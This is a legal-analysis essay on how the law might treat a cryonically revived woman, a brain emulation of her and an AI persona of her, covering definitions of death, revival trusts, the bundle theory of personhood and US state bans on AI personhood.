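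A cryonics customer has to stop being a legal person before being preserved. In *Cryopreservation and the death of legal personhood* (2024), the Australian legal scholar Kate Falconer argues that preserved people challenge three features of private law, which covers property, contracts and similar dealings. Private law treats personhood as ending at death, treats a person as a self-interested individual, and is badly equipped to weigh that individual's interests against society's. Preserved people are technically dead, yet they are physically present and depend entirely on the living to look after them, even when this harms the living.

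Joan's death in March 2035 ended her ownership of the house, her marriage to Peter and her ability to sue. Her contract with the preservation company is an exception. Death usually ends a contract that only the dead person could have performed, but this one requires her death, so Mullock and Romanis think that in England her executor could enforce it. But an estate normally ceases to exist once the heirs have their shares, so by 2040 there might be nobody left to enforce a contract meant to run for a century.

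Even a prompt lawsuit might achieve little. Laurence Pilegram had signed up with Alcor to have his whole body preserved, "no matter how damaged". When he died in 2015, its technicians preserved only his head. His son received the cremated remains of the rest and sued. Mullock and Romanis expect an English court would award a refund or a price reduction in such a case, but only a token sum for the lost chance of revival, because that chance is too speculative to value.

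Cryonics customers cannot secure their own preservation by will either, because English law does not treat a corpse as property that someone can bequeath, and funeral instructions are not binding. In 2016 a 14-year-old girl with terminal cancer, known as JS, asked the High Court to allow her preservation despite her estranged father's objection. The judge gave her mother the sole right to decide what happened to JS's body, and JS was preserved. His ruling set no precedent in favour of cryonics. He called for regulation after hospital staff reported that the volunteers who prepared the body were disorganised and poorly equipped.

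Preservation may still turn the body into property. Courts have made an exception for human remains that someone's "work or skill" has changed, such as anatomical specimens, and Mullock and Romanis suggest that a vitrified body could qualify. It might not, they add, because a specimen is changed permanently, while everyone involved in cryonics hopes to reverse the change. If the exception did apply, the company would own Joan's body in 2119 and could still claim to own it when she revived in 2120. A legislature could avoid this by providing that any such ownership ends when the body returns to life.

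### Was Joan ever dead?

Nearly every American state takes its definition of death from the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law of the early 1980s. Under the Act, a person is dead after sustaining either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Britain has no such statute, but its courts follow a medical definition that also requires irreversible loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe.

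In case A doctors reverse all of this. Whether Joan was dead in 2035 therefore depends on what "irreversible" means.

It could mean that no technology will ever restore the lost functions. On that reading, Joan's revival proves that she never died and her certificate was wrong. But a doctor in 2035 can't know what medicine will be able to do in 2120, so a doctor who applied this reading could hardly certify anyone dead whose brain was still intact.

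It could also mean that nobody can restore the functions with the means available at the time. On this reading, Joan was dead in 2035 and is alive in 2120, and her death certificate was correct. Patients are not dead when surgeons stop their hearts and brains by cooling, because the surgeons know how to restart them. Mullock and Romanis come close to this reading. They regard preserved people as legally dead because preserved people have no brain-stem function and there is no evidence that anyone could recover it, though they accept that a small theoretical possibility of recovery may leave room for debate.

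The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft revision of the model law, offers states the word "permanent" as an alternative to "irreversible". The draft explains that "irreversible" means "cannot be reversed" and "permanent" means "will not be reversed". Suppose the company preserved Joan's neighbour on the same day in the same way, and the neighbour's tank fails in 2119. Only the neighbour's loss of circulation turns out to have been permanent. Read literally, the "permanent" wording would mean that the neighbour died in 2035 and Joan did not, although there was no difference between their bodies that year. To avoid this result, a court would have to say that a reasonable prediction of permanence is enough for death, even if the prediction later fails.

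The commission drafted this wording with brain death in mind, and cryonics played no part in the choice it offered. Its drafting committee has since stopped work. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who led the committee, explain in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024) that a widely acceptable definition needed more time and debate.

For a public register, it seems best to read "irreversible" as "irreversible by the means available at the time". Doctors can apply that reading, and heirs can rely on the result. The drawback is that the law must allow for someone to be legally dead and later alive, which Falconer, writing for The Conversation, calls a "second (legal) life". This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because legal death is an official finding with effects on property and marriage. A court can accept that Joan was legally dead for 85 years without deciding whether she stopped existing.

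### Dead in California, alive in New Jersey

Legal death already depends on where someone is. In December 2013 Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old in Oakland, California, had a cardiac arrest after throat surgery. Three days after the operation, doctors declared her brain dead. A judge agreed, and the county issued a death certificate. Her family rejected the diagnosis and moved her, on a ventilator, to New Jersey. The legal scholar Alix Rogers explains that doctors there may not declare death on brain criteria if that would violate the patient's religious beliefs, and have to wait until the heart and breathing stop.

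Moving to New Jersey made McMath legally alive again. According to *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021), she became "statutorily resurrected", and the state treated her as a comatose patient for four and a half years. She went through puberty, and her family filmed what they took to be responses to commands. After she died of abdominal complications in June 2018, New Jersey issued a second death certificate, and KTVU's *Mother of Jahi McMath fights to bury her daughter in Bay Area* reports on the trouble her mother then had burying her.

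The family's compensation depended on which state was right. They wanted damages from the Oakland hospital for McMath's injuries, which only a living patient could claim. If she had died in 2013, California capped the family's compensation for non-financial losses at $250,000. A judge ruled that a jury could decide whether she was alive. The court papers collected in Thaddeus Pope's *Jahi McMath* show that her mother's malpractice suit and the federal suit over the death certificate were dismissed within eight months of her second death, so no jury decided the question.

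Joan could face the same problem if she died in one place and woke in another with a different definition of death. But McMath's case is a poor precedent for revival, because her family argued that the doctors had made a mistake and that she had never met California's own standard. Rogers points out that correcting such a mistake would be no more troubling than correcting the record of a sailor wrongly presumed lost at sea, and that California lets people amend an incorrect death certificate at any time. Joan's doctor made no mistake that anyone in 2035 could have noticed.

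### Living people whom the law counts as dead

People who have been declared dead do sometimes return, and courts have sometimes refused to recognise them as legally alive. The best-known American example is Donald Miller of Arcadia, Ohio. He lost his job, was drinking heavily, and disappeared in 1986, leaving two children and thousands of dollars of unpaid child support. His ex-wife, Robin, searched for him without success. In 1994 she asked a probate court to declare him dead so that the children could receive Social Security benefits, and Judge Allan Davis did so.

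Miller came back in about 2005 and learned from his parents that he was dead. In October 2013 he asked the court to reverse its ruling because he wanted his driving licence and Social Security number back. Robin opposed him. Her lawyer told CNN that she might have had to repay the benefits (Debucquoy-Dodley, 2013). Davis heard the case again and remarked that Miller seemed to be in good health. The Los Angeles Times' *Walking dead invade Ohio* quotes him as then telling Miller, "you're still deceased as far as the law is concerned."

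Davis was applying Chapter 2121 of the Ohio Revised Code, which lets a court presume that someone is dead after five years' unexplained absence. The court may cancel its decree on proof that the person is alive, but only "within a three-year period from the date of the decree". Miller was 16 years too late, and he did not appeal.

In 2014 the federal Social Security Administration took the opposite view and demanded $47,256 from Miller's daughters, arguing that their father had been alive when they received the benefits. Lowering the Bar's *Feds Say Legally Dead Is Slightly Alive* (2014) notes that the agency reportedly planned to pursue Miller himself only if neither the daughters nor their mother could pay. The agency dropped the demand that December.

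Nobody in that courtroom doubted that Miller was alive or that he was Donald Miller. A revived Joan could prove the same things about herself, but if a law like Ohio's applied to her, she would be 82 years too late to reverse her legal death. The law does not apply directly, since it covers people who vanish, and Joan died in front of a doctor. But it shows how a sensible rule about property can do damage elsewhere. For three years after the decree, heirs who sell the missing person's land must promise the court to repay its value if the owner turns up. After that, they no longer risk having to repay it. A deadline makes sense for property, because nobody can plan a life around a house they might have to give back, but it makes no sense for a driving licence. Ohio's law applies the same deadline to both by treating the death as real "for all purposes".

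Constantin Reliu left Romania in the 1990s to work as a cook in Turkey and lost touch with his family. His wife had a court declare him dead, which he discovered when he returned in January 2018. That March, a court in Vaslui refused to annul his death certificate because he had filed "too late", according to the Associated Press' *Court rejects Romanian man's claim that he is alive* (2018). Free Malaysia Today's *Romanian court annuls man’s death certificate* (2018) reports that he tried again in the town of Bârlad, where a court annulled it in July.

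Other cases involve people who never went missing. Lal Bihari, an Indian farmer, was officially dead from 1975 to 1994 because a relative who wanted his land had bribed an official to record his death. He founded an association for others in the same position. In France, a court treated Jeanne Pouchain as dead in 2017 during a long dispute with a former employee of her cleaning firm. She lost her identity papers and health cover, and in 2021 she was still trying to prove that she was alive.

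All four were alive the whole time, so the records were false from the start. Courts can correct a false record, though they sometimes refuse. Joan's record is harder to correct because, on the best reading of "irreversible", it was true.

### Three ways to change the record

A court or legislature could void Joan's death record from the start, cancel it from 2120 onwards, or leave it alone and register the woman as somebody new. These remedies have very different effects in case A.

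| | Void from the start | Cancel from 2120 | Register a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the register says | Joan never died | Joan was dead from 2035 to 2120 | Joan is still dead |
| Her age in law | About 157 | 72, if the law leaves out the years of death | Somebody has to choose one |
| Marriage to Peter | Lasted until his death | Ended in 2035 | Was never hers |
| House and savings | The heirs took a living woman's property | The heirs keep them | The heirs keep them |
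| Life insurance | Paid by mistake | Properly paid | Properly paid |
| The cyclist she hit in 2030 | She can answer for it | She can answer for it | Nobody can |

**Voiding the record**, as was done for Reliu, suited him because he had been alive in Turkey all along. For Joan, it would reopen 85 years of other people's affairs. Sega gives the example of a landowner who disappears and returns twenty years later to find an expensive hotel on her empty plot. It is unclear whether she should get the hotel or the price of an empty plot. Everyone who inherited Joan's house is dead, and her great-grandchildren may have bought it from a stranger.

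Life insurance causes a worse problem, because many customers use it to pay for their preservation. Suppose Joan's policy paid the company $200,000, and that she could have cashed it in for $30,000 just before she died. Ohio's law treats the $30,000 as something the insured person already had. The other $170,000 existed only because of her supposed death, so whoever received it must return it with interest. If a law like this had no time limit and the interest were 3% a year, compounded, the debt in 2120 would be

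$170,000 × 1.03^85 ≈ $2.1 million.

The company that had just revived her would owe this sum because it had succeeded.

Voiding would also change the legal character of what the company did in 2035. If Joan was never dead, its technicians drained the blood of a living woman and filled her with toxic chemicals. They acted lawfully on the information they had, but no company would want to rely on that defence.

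The danger is clearest when a spouse has remarried. Suppose the doctors had revived Joan in 2045, when Peter was alive and had married again. If the law treated her as never having died, Peter would have two wives. Ohio's missing-persons law deals with this sensibly. The decree of death dissolves the marriage, and cancelling the decree does not restore it. Peter and Joan could remarry if Peter were single and both wanted to.

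**Cancelling the record from 2120 onwards** leaves all these past transactions alone, so nobody has to return a house or a pension. Joan gets back her name, her nationality and her ability to sue. According to Never Yet Melted's *Probate Judge Tells Ohio Man He’s Still Legally Dead* (2013), Ohio law professor John Martin suggested something similar for Miller, saying the law could allow a returning person a clean start after a certain period.

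The drawback is that revived people could become what Falconer calls "cryonic refugees", who wake up with no money and no one to turn to. A legislature could help by giving them a limited time to reclaim property that heirs still hold and did not pay for, as Ohio does for missing people who return. Ohio also lets the heirs deduct what they spent on looking after the property. After 85 years there would seldom be much left to reclaim, so a returning Joan would probably need public support, like any other destitute adult.

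*Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (Anissimov, 2008) describes a talk in which Lori Rhodes proposed a certificate for the "reversible cessation of life", to be followed by a certificate of revival. The customer's Social Security number would carry a B during preservation and an R afterwards. The revival certificate is a good idea. However, American law defines death as irreversible, so calling Joan's condition reversible on the first certificate would come close to saying that she was alive. Nobody in 2035 could know that her condition was reversible, either. An ordinary death certificate with a note of where the company stored the body would serve the same purpose.

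**Registering a new person** would avoid any court dispute about death. Sega thinks a revived person's identity should depend on how much of the mind has survived. With full psychological continuity, she is the person who died. After significant changes of personality she is more like an heir, and after a total transformation she is somebody new. But he predicts that the law will probably treat revived people as heirs of the deceased.

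One of Sega's analogies is with frozen embryos, which may inherit from a donor if they are later born. This does not help Joan much, because her estate closed in the 2030s and an heir who turned up in 2120 would find nothing to inherit unless somebody had kept a share for her. A new registration would also leave the woman in case A with no recorded parents, no engineering degree and perhaps no nationality, though letting her keep them would harm nobody else. Sega's analogy with changing legal gender fits her better. The record changes, but people keep their property and civil rights because they are the same person throughout.

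In case A, cancelling the record from 2120 is the best of the three options. The main reason to void it instead would be that Joan needed something only an unbroken legal life could give her, and the obvious candidate is the money she set aside.

### The money set aside for revival

Cryonics customers who do not want to be poor when they are revived can try to leave money to themselves, usually through a trust. In a trust, one person or company, the trustee, legally owns property but must use it for the benefit of somebody else, the beneficiary. Lawyers call the cryonics version a personal revival trust.

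*Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead* (Levenberg, 2011) describes two obstacles. Almost every trust needs a beneficiary whom a court can identify, and a dead person cannot be one. The law also limits how long the dead can control property. The traditional rule against perpetuities requires a future interest to vest, meaning that it must definitely belong to someone, within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. Many Australian jurisdictions instead set a fixed limit of 80 years.

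Suppose Joan's will created her trust in March 2035 under an 80-year limit, and she wakes in 2120. The fund had to vest by March 2115, so the trustee would already have had to pay it to the next beneficiaries, probably Alice's grandchildren, who may have spent it in good faith. Voiding her death would not restore the trust, because a will has no effect while its maker is alive. At most, it would give her a claim against the people who received the money. Cancelling the record would give her no claim.

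Careful drafting could have helped. Levenberg compares a preserved customer to a child not yet conceived. The law already protects the interests of such possible children, and a court can appoint someone to represent them. He acknowledges that the comparison is weak in one respect, since children are born all the time but nobody has ever been revived from cryopreservation. He replies that trust law has relied on stranger assumptions. For centuries, courts applying the perpetuities rule assumed that a woman of eighty could still have a baby.

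A less ambitious plan is an ordinary trust for Joan's descendants, with a clause that ends it and pays her if she returns. Levenberg thinks nobody could challenge the clause until she returned. But the trust would still have to be set up somewhere that allows very long trusts. Sega advises customers to choose such a place, and noted in 2005 that some American states had abolished the perpetuities rule and that Florida allowed 360 years. Charitable trusts can last for ever, so Joan could also have left the money to the poor until her return, though courts do not usually let people attach a private benefit to a charity. Levenberg's most modest suggestion is a trust for the care of her grave, which the law allows to be perpetual. Joan's storage tank would count as her grave, and she would receive whatever remained if she was revived. Courts would allow only a reasonable sum for this, perhaps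 $100,000.

A trust that lasted long enough would still have to pay the right person, and Falconer points out that the law does not yet say whether a revived customer is the same legal person as before. Cancelling the death record would settle this for Joan. She does not need an unbroken legal life to get the money either, because a better-drafted trust, in a place with no time limit on trusts, would let her collect it in 2120 without anyone having to pretend that she had been alive since 2035.

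### Why the emulation is harder to fit in

The emulation in case B can't use the same remedy, because Joan's body never came back to life. Her death certificate is still correct on every reading of "irreversible" or "permanent" that applies to organs. Ohio's law requires proof that the missing person "is in fact alive", and a judge who could not reverse Donald Miller's legal death would hardly be more willing to reverse Joan's for an emulation.

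A legislature could redefine death as the irreversible loss of a person's mind, so that a successful emulation would count as a return. If the new definition applied retroactively, Joan would never have been dead. The technicians who sliced her brain would have been operating on a living woman, and they would have killed her if the emulation had failed. Applying the definition only from the day the emulation starts would avoid this problem, but the law would still have to accept that the emulation is Joan, which theories of identity disagree about. If a second copy were made, both could apply for her entry in the register.

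Identity is also harder to prove for the emulation. The woman in case A has Joan's fingerprints and DNA, which an official could compare with old records in an afternoon. The emulation has neither, so its claim depends on the scanning firm's records.

The death record is therefore another reason to recognise the emulation as a new person, although that was the worst choice for the revived woman. Registering a new person leaves the true death certificate unchanged. The main drawback is that the emulation may not receive the revival fund, since a trustee who has promised to pay Joan Tarrant cannot safely pay somebody else. Joan could have prevented this in 2031 by naming as beneficiary any person restored from her body or brain, whether or not that person was legally Joan. Even then, the emulation could collect only if the law allowed it to own money.

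## Which legal status to give

Owning money is one of several powers that come with being a legal person. The emulation in case B would also want the power to sue the firm that runs it, rent its own servers and stop anyone from deleting it. A legislature could give it all, some or none of these powers. The choice hardly arises in case A, because once a court cancels Joan's death record, she is a natural person with all of them.

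### The separable parts of legal personhood

Lawyers have traditionally held that a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, and that everything else is a thing. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), Visa Kurki calls this the Orthodox View and argues it is too crude. Animal cruelty laws arguably give a cow a right not to be tortured, but few lawyers would call the cow a legal person. An outlaw in medieval England had lost his rights, yet nobody could own him, so he was not a thing either.

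Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats legal personhood as a cluster of separable elements, which he calls incidents. Some are passive, meaning their holder does not have to do or understand anything. A newborn baby has them. The law protects her life, liberty and body, she can own property, nobody can own her, and a representative can sue in her name. The active elements usually come with adulthood. An adult can sign her own contracts and is legally responsible for her own crimes and debts.

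A being does not need every element to be a legal person, and one with only a few can be a legal person for limited purposes. So a legislature could let the emulation own property without letting it sign contracts, or protect it from deletion without making it liable for damage. Kurki's theory is meant to explain what legal personhood consists of, and it leaves open who ought to have it. He admits that the Orthodox View is simpler and draws a clearer line between persons and things.

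### What happens if nobody changes the law

The legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin argue in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021) that existing rules could leave an emulation as somebody's property. Their example is the Amazon comedy series *Upload*, in which a company called Horizen copies the minds of dying people into a virtual afterlife. Horizen owns whatever the copies create there, and the living relatives who pay the subscription can have the copies frozen, altered or deleted. Marinotti and Lubin trace this outcome to real rules on copyright, contract and personhood.

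The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human being created it. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in 2025, ruling that an AI cannot be an "author" under the Copyright Act (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). In 2020 a court in Shenzhen, China, allowed copyright in stories written by an AI called Dreamwriter, but it gave the rights to Tencent, the company behind the program. If courts treat Joan's emulation like Dreamwriter, it will have no rights in any bridge it designs.

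The contract rules concern contracts of adhesion, whose standard terms a customer can only take or leave. According to Marinotti and Lubin, California courts enforce such terms even when one side had far more bargaining power, unless the terms are overly harsh or one-sided. The hero of *Upload* accepts Horizen's terms while dying on a hospital trolley.

The lack of legal personhood makes both problems much worse. A court may not regard the emulation's treatment as harsh to anyone, and the emulation cannot sue if the firm breaks its own terms. The law does not let a living woman sell herself into servitude, but the emulation that has to live under Joan's contract lacks that protection because it is not a legal person.

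Marinotti and Lubin somewhat overstate what the other rules do by themselves. The American copyright rule would deny the emulation copyright in its work but wouldn't give it to the firm, which would need a contract or a ruling like the one in Shenzhen. A court could also consider whether the terms were fair to the Joan who signed them in 2031, since she was a legal person and expected to live under them. But somebody would have to bring that case in 2120, when her estate no longer exists and the emulation has no right to sue.

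### Six statuses, from weakest to strongest

*The Right to be Uploaded* (Kamil Muzyka, 2013) describes three ways the law could treat an emulation: as property, as a non-person with some human rights, or as a human person. Guardianship, trusts and companies, and purpose-built legal categories would fall between the last two.

| Status | Who can sue for it | Who owns its earnings | Who signs its contracts | Who can refuse deletion |
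|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned software | The firm, for damage to its property | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Protected property | The firm, while the state prosecutes abuse | The firm | The firm | The state, where the law forbids deletion |
| Ward | Its guardian, in its name | The emulation | Its guardian | Its guardian |
| Beneficiary of a trust or company | The trustee or company | The trustee or company | The trustee or company | The trustee or company, if it controls the servers |
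| New legal category | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
| Natural person | The emulation | The emulation | The emulation | The emulation |

Marinotti and Lubin fear that the law would treat an emulation as owned software. The firm that owned it could then sell or edit it, and Muzyka imagines owners telling it that "we can rewind you, we can erase you". Even a kind owner would offer little security, because if the firm went bankrupt, its creditors would have a claim on its assets, including the emulation.

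Muzyka also considers treating emulations like human remains, which the law protects from desecration. A family might then keep an emulation like an urn of ashes and switch it on for birthdays and anniversaries. He thinks living like this could drive anyone insane. Giving emulations this status would also mean assuming that they are not alive, which they dispute.

If the emulation were protected property, somebody would still own it, but the law would forbid harmful alterations and allow disposal only in specified circumstances, as with livestock. Muzyka thought lawmakers might well choose this, because an emulation has no human body and no biological parents. He expected owners to send such emulations to do dangerous work that needs a human touch. Enforcement would be weak because it depends on an inspector noticing the abuse and caring about it. The court would have to reject a claim brought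 by Joan's emulation, even though the emulation, unlike a cow, could understand what a lawsuit is and write the claim itself.

A ward, like a baby, has the passive elements of Kurki's bundle. The emulation would own its earnings and nobody would own it, but a guardian would go to court and sign contracts for it. This would suit an emulation that woke up confused or badly damaged. It would fail if the firm became the guardian, because the firm would then have to decide whether to sue itself on the emulation's behalf.

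Permanent guardianship is also degrading for a competent adult. The UN convention on disability, which Kurki quotes, requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others". For an emulation whose original is still alive, Muzyka suggests that the original countersign most of the emulation's decisions for perhaps three to five years. The emulation would then become a separate adult. If the original died during that period, an appointed representative would take over. Joan's emulation could start with such a representative, who would have to be independent of the firm.

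A trust or company could look after the emulation without the emulation being a legal person. Kurki calls this indirect legal personhood. A legislature can protect a mountain by making it a legal person, or by creating a management body, itself a legal person, to protect it. Similarly, a company called Joan Tarrant Ltd could rent servers, hire technicians and sue the scanning firm.

Having a company hold the emulation is attractive because much of the arrangement needs no new law. But the company would be the legal person, and it would own the emulation. The directors could vote to close the company, or somebody could buy the shares and gain control of the emulation. A trust is safer, but the law would not recognise the emulation as a beneficiary, so the legislature might have to allow a trust for its upkeep and give a human the power to enforce it.

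A new legal category would let the legislature choose which rights and duties to include. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. *Tool or Colleague?* reports that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter condemning the idea.

According to Kurki, an AI's legal personhood can vary in how far its assets are separate from its owner's, how far it can make its own transactions, and how far it is liable for the harm it causes. Each of these three scales has three settings, which gives 27 combinations, though some make little sense. For example, an AI with full liability and no assets could not pay compensation.

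None of these 27 combinations determines whether the emulation has a right not to be deleted, because that right falls under the passive elements. A legislature mainly worried about accidents could easily create a category whose members have to pay for damage but whose lives are not protected. The European Parliament's suggestion was about damage, so it would have been a poor model for Joan.

Natural personhood would give the emulation everything in Kurki's bundle. Muzyka supports this status by arguing that if an artificial arm is part of the person whose brain controls it, then an artificial brain that carries on the work of the old one still contains a human being. This argument assumes that the person survives the move to a computer, which bodily theories of identity deny. Muzyka's other version of natural personhood avoids this difficulty by treating the emulation as the original's fully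 grown descendant, with the same surname and a different first name. The emulation would legally be an adult from the first day, but would not take over the original's copyrights or seats on company boards.

This status fits the earlier conclusion that the emulation is best treated as a new person with some of Joan's ties. The main danger is that society might mistakenly give expensive rights to something that feels nothing. Much of the law also assumes that a person has a body, so a court would have to decide where the emulation lives and what a prison sentence would mean for someone who can run at a hundredth of normal speed.

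### The case against a partial status

If the emulation is a moral person with an adult's mind, every status below natural personhood withholds something the law gives to other adults. The gap could be serious. Kurki imagines a woman who can own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences, and he finds it strange to call her a legal person. An emulation with a bank account and no protection from deletion would be in the same position.

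The source of the rights matters too. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) calls juristic persons "fictional" and natural persons "non-fictional", and treats the two categories as mutually exclusive. On this account, the law creates a company but only recognises a human being, whose rights rest on facts about her nature, such as her dignity. Calling the emulation a fictional person would therefore imply that the legislature had granted its right to exist and could withdraw it.

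*Legal Personhood of Potential People* recommends an approach that has this problem. The paper adopts legal scholar Jessica Berg's theory that a natural person must be biologically human and born alive. Other beings that are conscious or can suffer may become juristic persons, but their rights should not infringe those of natural persons. Joan was born alive and the emulation was not, so on this theory the emulation's interests would give way whenever they conflicted with a human being's rights, possibly including its owner's right to the servers.

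A partial status could also be hard to end, because firms that profited from emulated workers would lobby to keep it and the workers would have no vote. If the status is meant to be temporary, the statute therefore has to set an end date or require a review.

The best reason to give an emulation partial legal status is doubt about whether it is a moral person. An official in doubt can decide on each element of the bundle separately, granting it if the probability that the emulation is a moral person exceeds R/(R + D). R is the harm of wrongly granting that element, and D is the harm of wrongly refusing it. The following ratios are invented.

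- For protection from deletion, suppose that wrongly refusing is 99 times as bad as wrongly granting. The threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.
- For the power to sign contracts alone, suppose it is 4 times as bad. The threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.
- For the vote, suppose it is 3 times as bad. The threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

The official who gave the emulation a 28% probability of being a moral person would grant all three. The colleague who gave it 3.5% would grant only protection from deletion. As the evidence improved and the probability approached 100%, the emulation would pass every threshold, and a partial status would no longer be justified.

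Some elements are useless without others, so an official cannot consider each one entirely separately. Protection from deletion, for example, means little if only the firm can go to court about it. The emulation also needs a representative who can sue, and a rule that stops the firm from selling it to somebody in a country without such protection.

For case B, the best course is to make the emulation a ward as soon as it starts running, with an independent guardian and a fixed date for review. Nobody would own it, and nobody could delete it in the meantime. If the official then concludes that the probability is high enough, the emulation should become a natural person. A company might still be useful for holding its money, as it is for many humans, but the emulation's life should never depend on the company's survival.

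### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out some of these options, or are trying to. Tony Rost, in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. These measures differ a good deal, and their wording would determine whether they cover an emulation.

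Idaho's law, in force since 2022, provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood" (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023). It exempts companies and other bodies that Idaho already recognised. Liebman recounts that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots. Her first draft would have denied personhood to all "animals", including human beings, and she seems to have noticed the problem two days after the first hearing.

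The section does not define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for the emulation could argue that its intelligence is not artificial, because its wiring grew in Joan's head and no engineer designed it. A court would more likely apply the everyday meaning, which covers almost any software that appears to think. Even if the lawyer won that point, the court might still call the emulation an inanimate object.

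A better argument rests on the word "granted" in the statute. If Alexander and colleagues are right that the law recognises natural persons and does not create them, a judge who recognised the emulation would not be granting it anything. The argument is clever but risky, because most judges would probably see it as a way round the statute.

Utah's law, in force since May 2024, rules out that argument. Under Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), courts and other public bodies may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, weather and plants. The last kind is any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being, which the law defines as a member of *Homo sapiens*. Utah also leaves "artificial intelligence" undefined, but an emulation would almost certainly count as that or as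 an inanimate object. It would not fall under the last kind, because taxonomic domains are the broadest groups into which biologists sort living things.

Utah also defines legal personhood to include the rights of persons other than individuals, so its courts could not treat the emulation itself as a sort of company. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a state court to rule on the law, which it calls "vague and unconstitutional on its face". The case was still pending in June 2026.

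Tennessee's wording is the clearest. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that the measure became law in April 2026. In Tennessee's statutes, "person" now excludes artificial intelligence, computer algorithms, "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". An emulation is a software program, whatever else it may be, so the exclusion covers it. The exclusion would also cause trouble for human beings if surgeons ever gradually replaced a patient's brain with electronic parts, because the state would at some point have to decide whether she had become a type of machine.

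Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed a ban on AI personhood from a bill before passing it in 2023, although the state often appears on lists of states with such bans, including The Regulatory Review's. The bill they passed kept a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. It does not forbid giving rights to an emulation, although an emulation would probably still need a new statute to get them.

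Other measures were not yet law at the last report:

- **Ohio.** Under House Bill 469, as The Regulatory Review quotes it, "no AI system shall be considered to possess consciousness". It was pending in June 2026. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition* describes an Ohio bill that would also stop AI systems from acting as spouses, managers or property owners. A court would probably treat an emulation as an AI system. The emulation could then neither own property nor run the company that looked after it.
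- **Kentucky.** In September 2026 James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill. It would confirm that AI cannot be "considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability". Whether it would cover an emulation depends on how the bill defines AI. Its concern with criminal liability is no reason to exclude one.
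- **Oklahoma.** The House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor told reporters that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. By June nearly all the state's AI bills had stalled, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports.
- **Missouri, South Carolina and Washington.** Bills in all three states copy Utah's list and definitions, so they would probably cover an emulation for the same reasons. A separate Missouri bill declares AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. All were pending in June 2026.

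Ohio's bill and Missouri's separate bill go further than the others because they rule out consciousness as well as legal personhood. A Utah judge could accept that an emulation was in agony and still deny that it was a legal person, whereas a judge applying Ohio's bill could not consider whether it was conscious. When someone asked the Ohio sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", meaning that human beings bear the image of God. That doctrine does not obviously exclude a working model of a human being's brain.

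Bans on personhood still leave the weaker options open. Utah's ban covers nonhuman animals, but the state can still punish cruelty to them, so it could also forbid tormenting an emulation. A human trustee or an ordinary company could probably hold money for the emulation's upkeep. But a state with a ban like Utah's could not make the emulation a ward with its own rights, or a natural person, until the legislature changed the law.

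Rost objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He suggests that each should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a report from a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review. Either would help, but a state that wants to keep its ban on chatbots could more simply help people like Joan by exempting brain emulations. Idaho exempted companies in a single sentence, and could add a second for emulations. Legislators would have to define an emulation tightly enough that no firm could relabel a chatbot as one.

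### How the law treats the persona

The persona in case C is owned software, which seems the right status for it at present. The law mainly protects the person whom the persona imitates. Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, explains that Tennessee lets people sue anyone who publishes a person's voice or likeness knowing that the person did not authorise it. They can also sue anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to make such imitations. An Ohio law in force since March 2026 forbids using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission in order to sell a product or make intimate images.

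Some likeness laws protect the dead and let heirs enforce that protection. California's protection lasts for 70 years after death, but it covers only people whose likeness has commercial value. Joan, a retired bridge engineer, might never qualify. If she did, her protection would end in 2105, so a firm could launch her persona in 2120 without asking anyone.

These laws protect Joan and her family from the persona's makers, but they don't protect the persona. If someone deleted it, the firm could complain about losing its property and the great-grandchildren about losing a subscription they had paid for, but nobody could sue on the persona's behalf. The persona's skill at imitating Joan is not good evidence that such software can feel. If there were good evidence, the law would have to give the persona at least the status of protected property.

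In May 2025, at the sentencing of the man who killed Christopher Pelkey, an Arizona judge watched an AI video in which Pelkey appeared to address his killer. Pelkey's family made the video, and his sister wrote the words. Legally, it was a statement from the family, of the kind American courts let victims' families make before sentencing.

The same approach would work for Joan's persona. If it said in court that Joan forgave the driver who had injured Alice, the judge should treat this as a statement by whoever made or commissioned the software, and would not need to ask whether Joan had returned.

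Likeness laws could cause a problem in case B because the emulation speaks with Joan's voice. If the firm had started it in 2045, her heirs might still have controlled the use of that voice. Joan could give permission in advance in her contract, and a court would probably accept it. A legislature that recognised emulations as persons would do better to state plainly that a person may use the voice she has.

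### Personhood based on continuity

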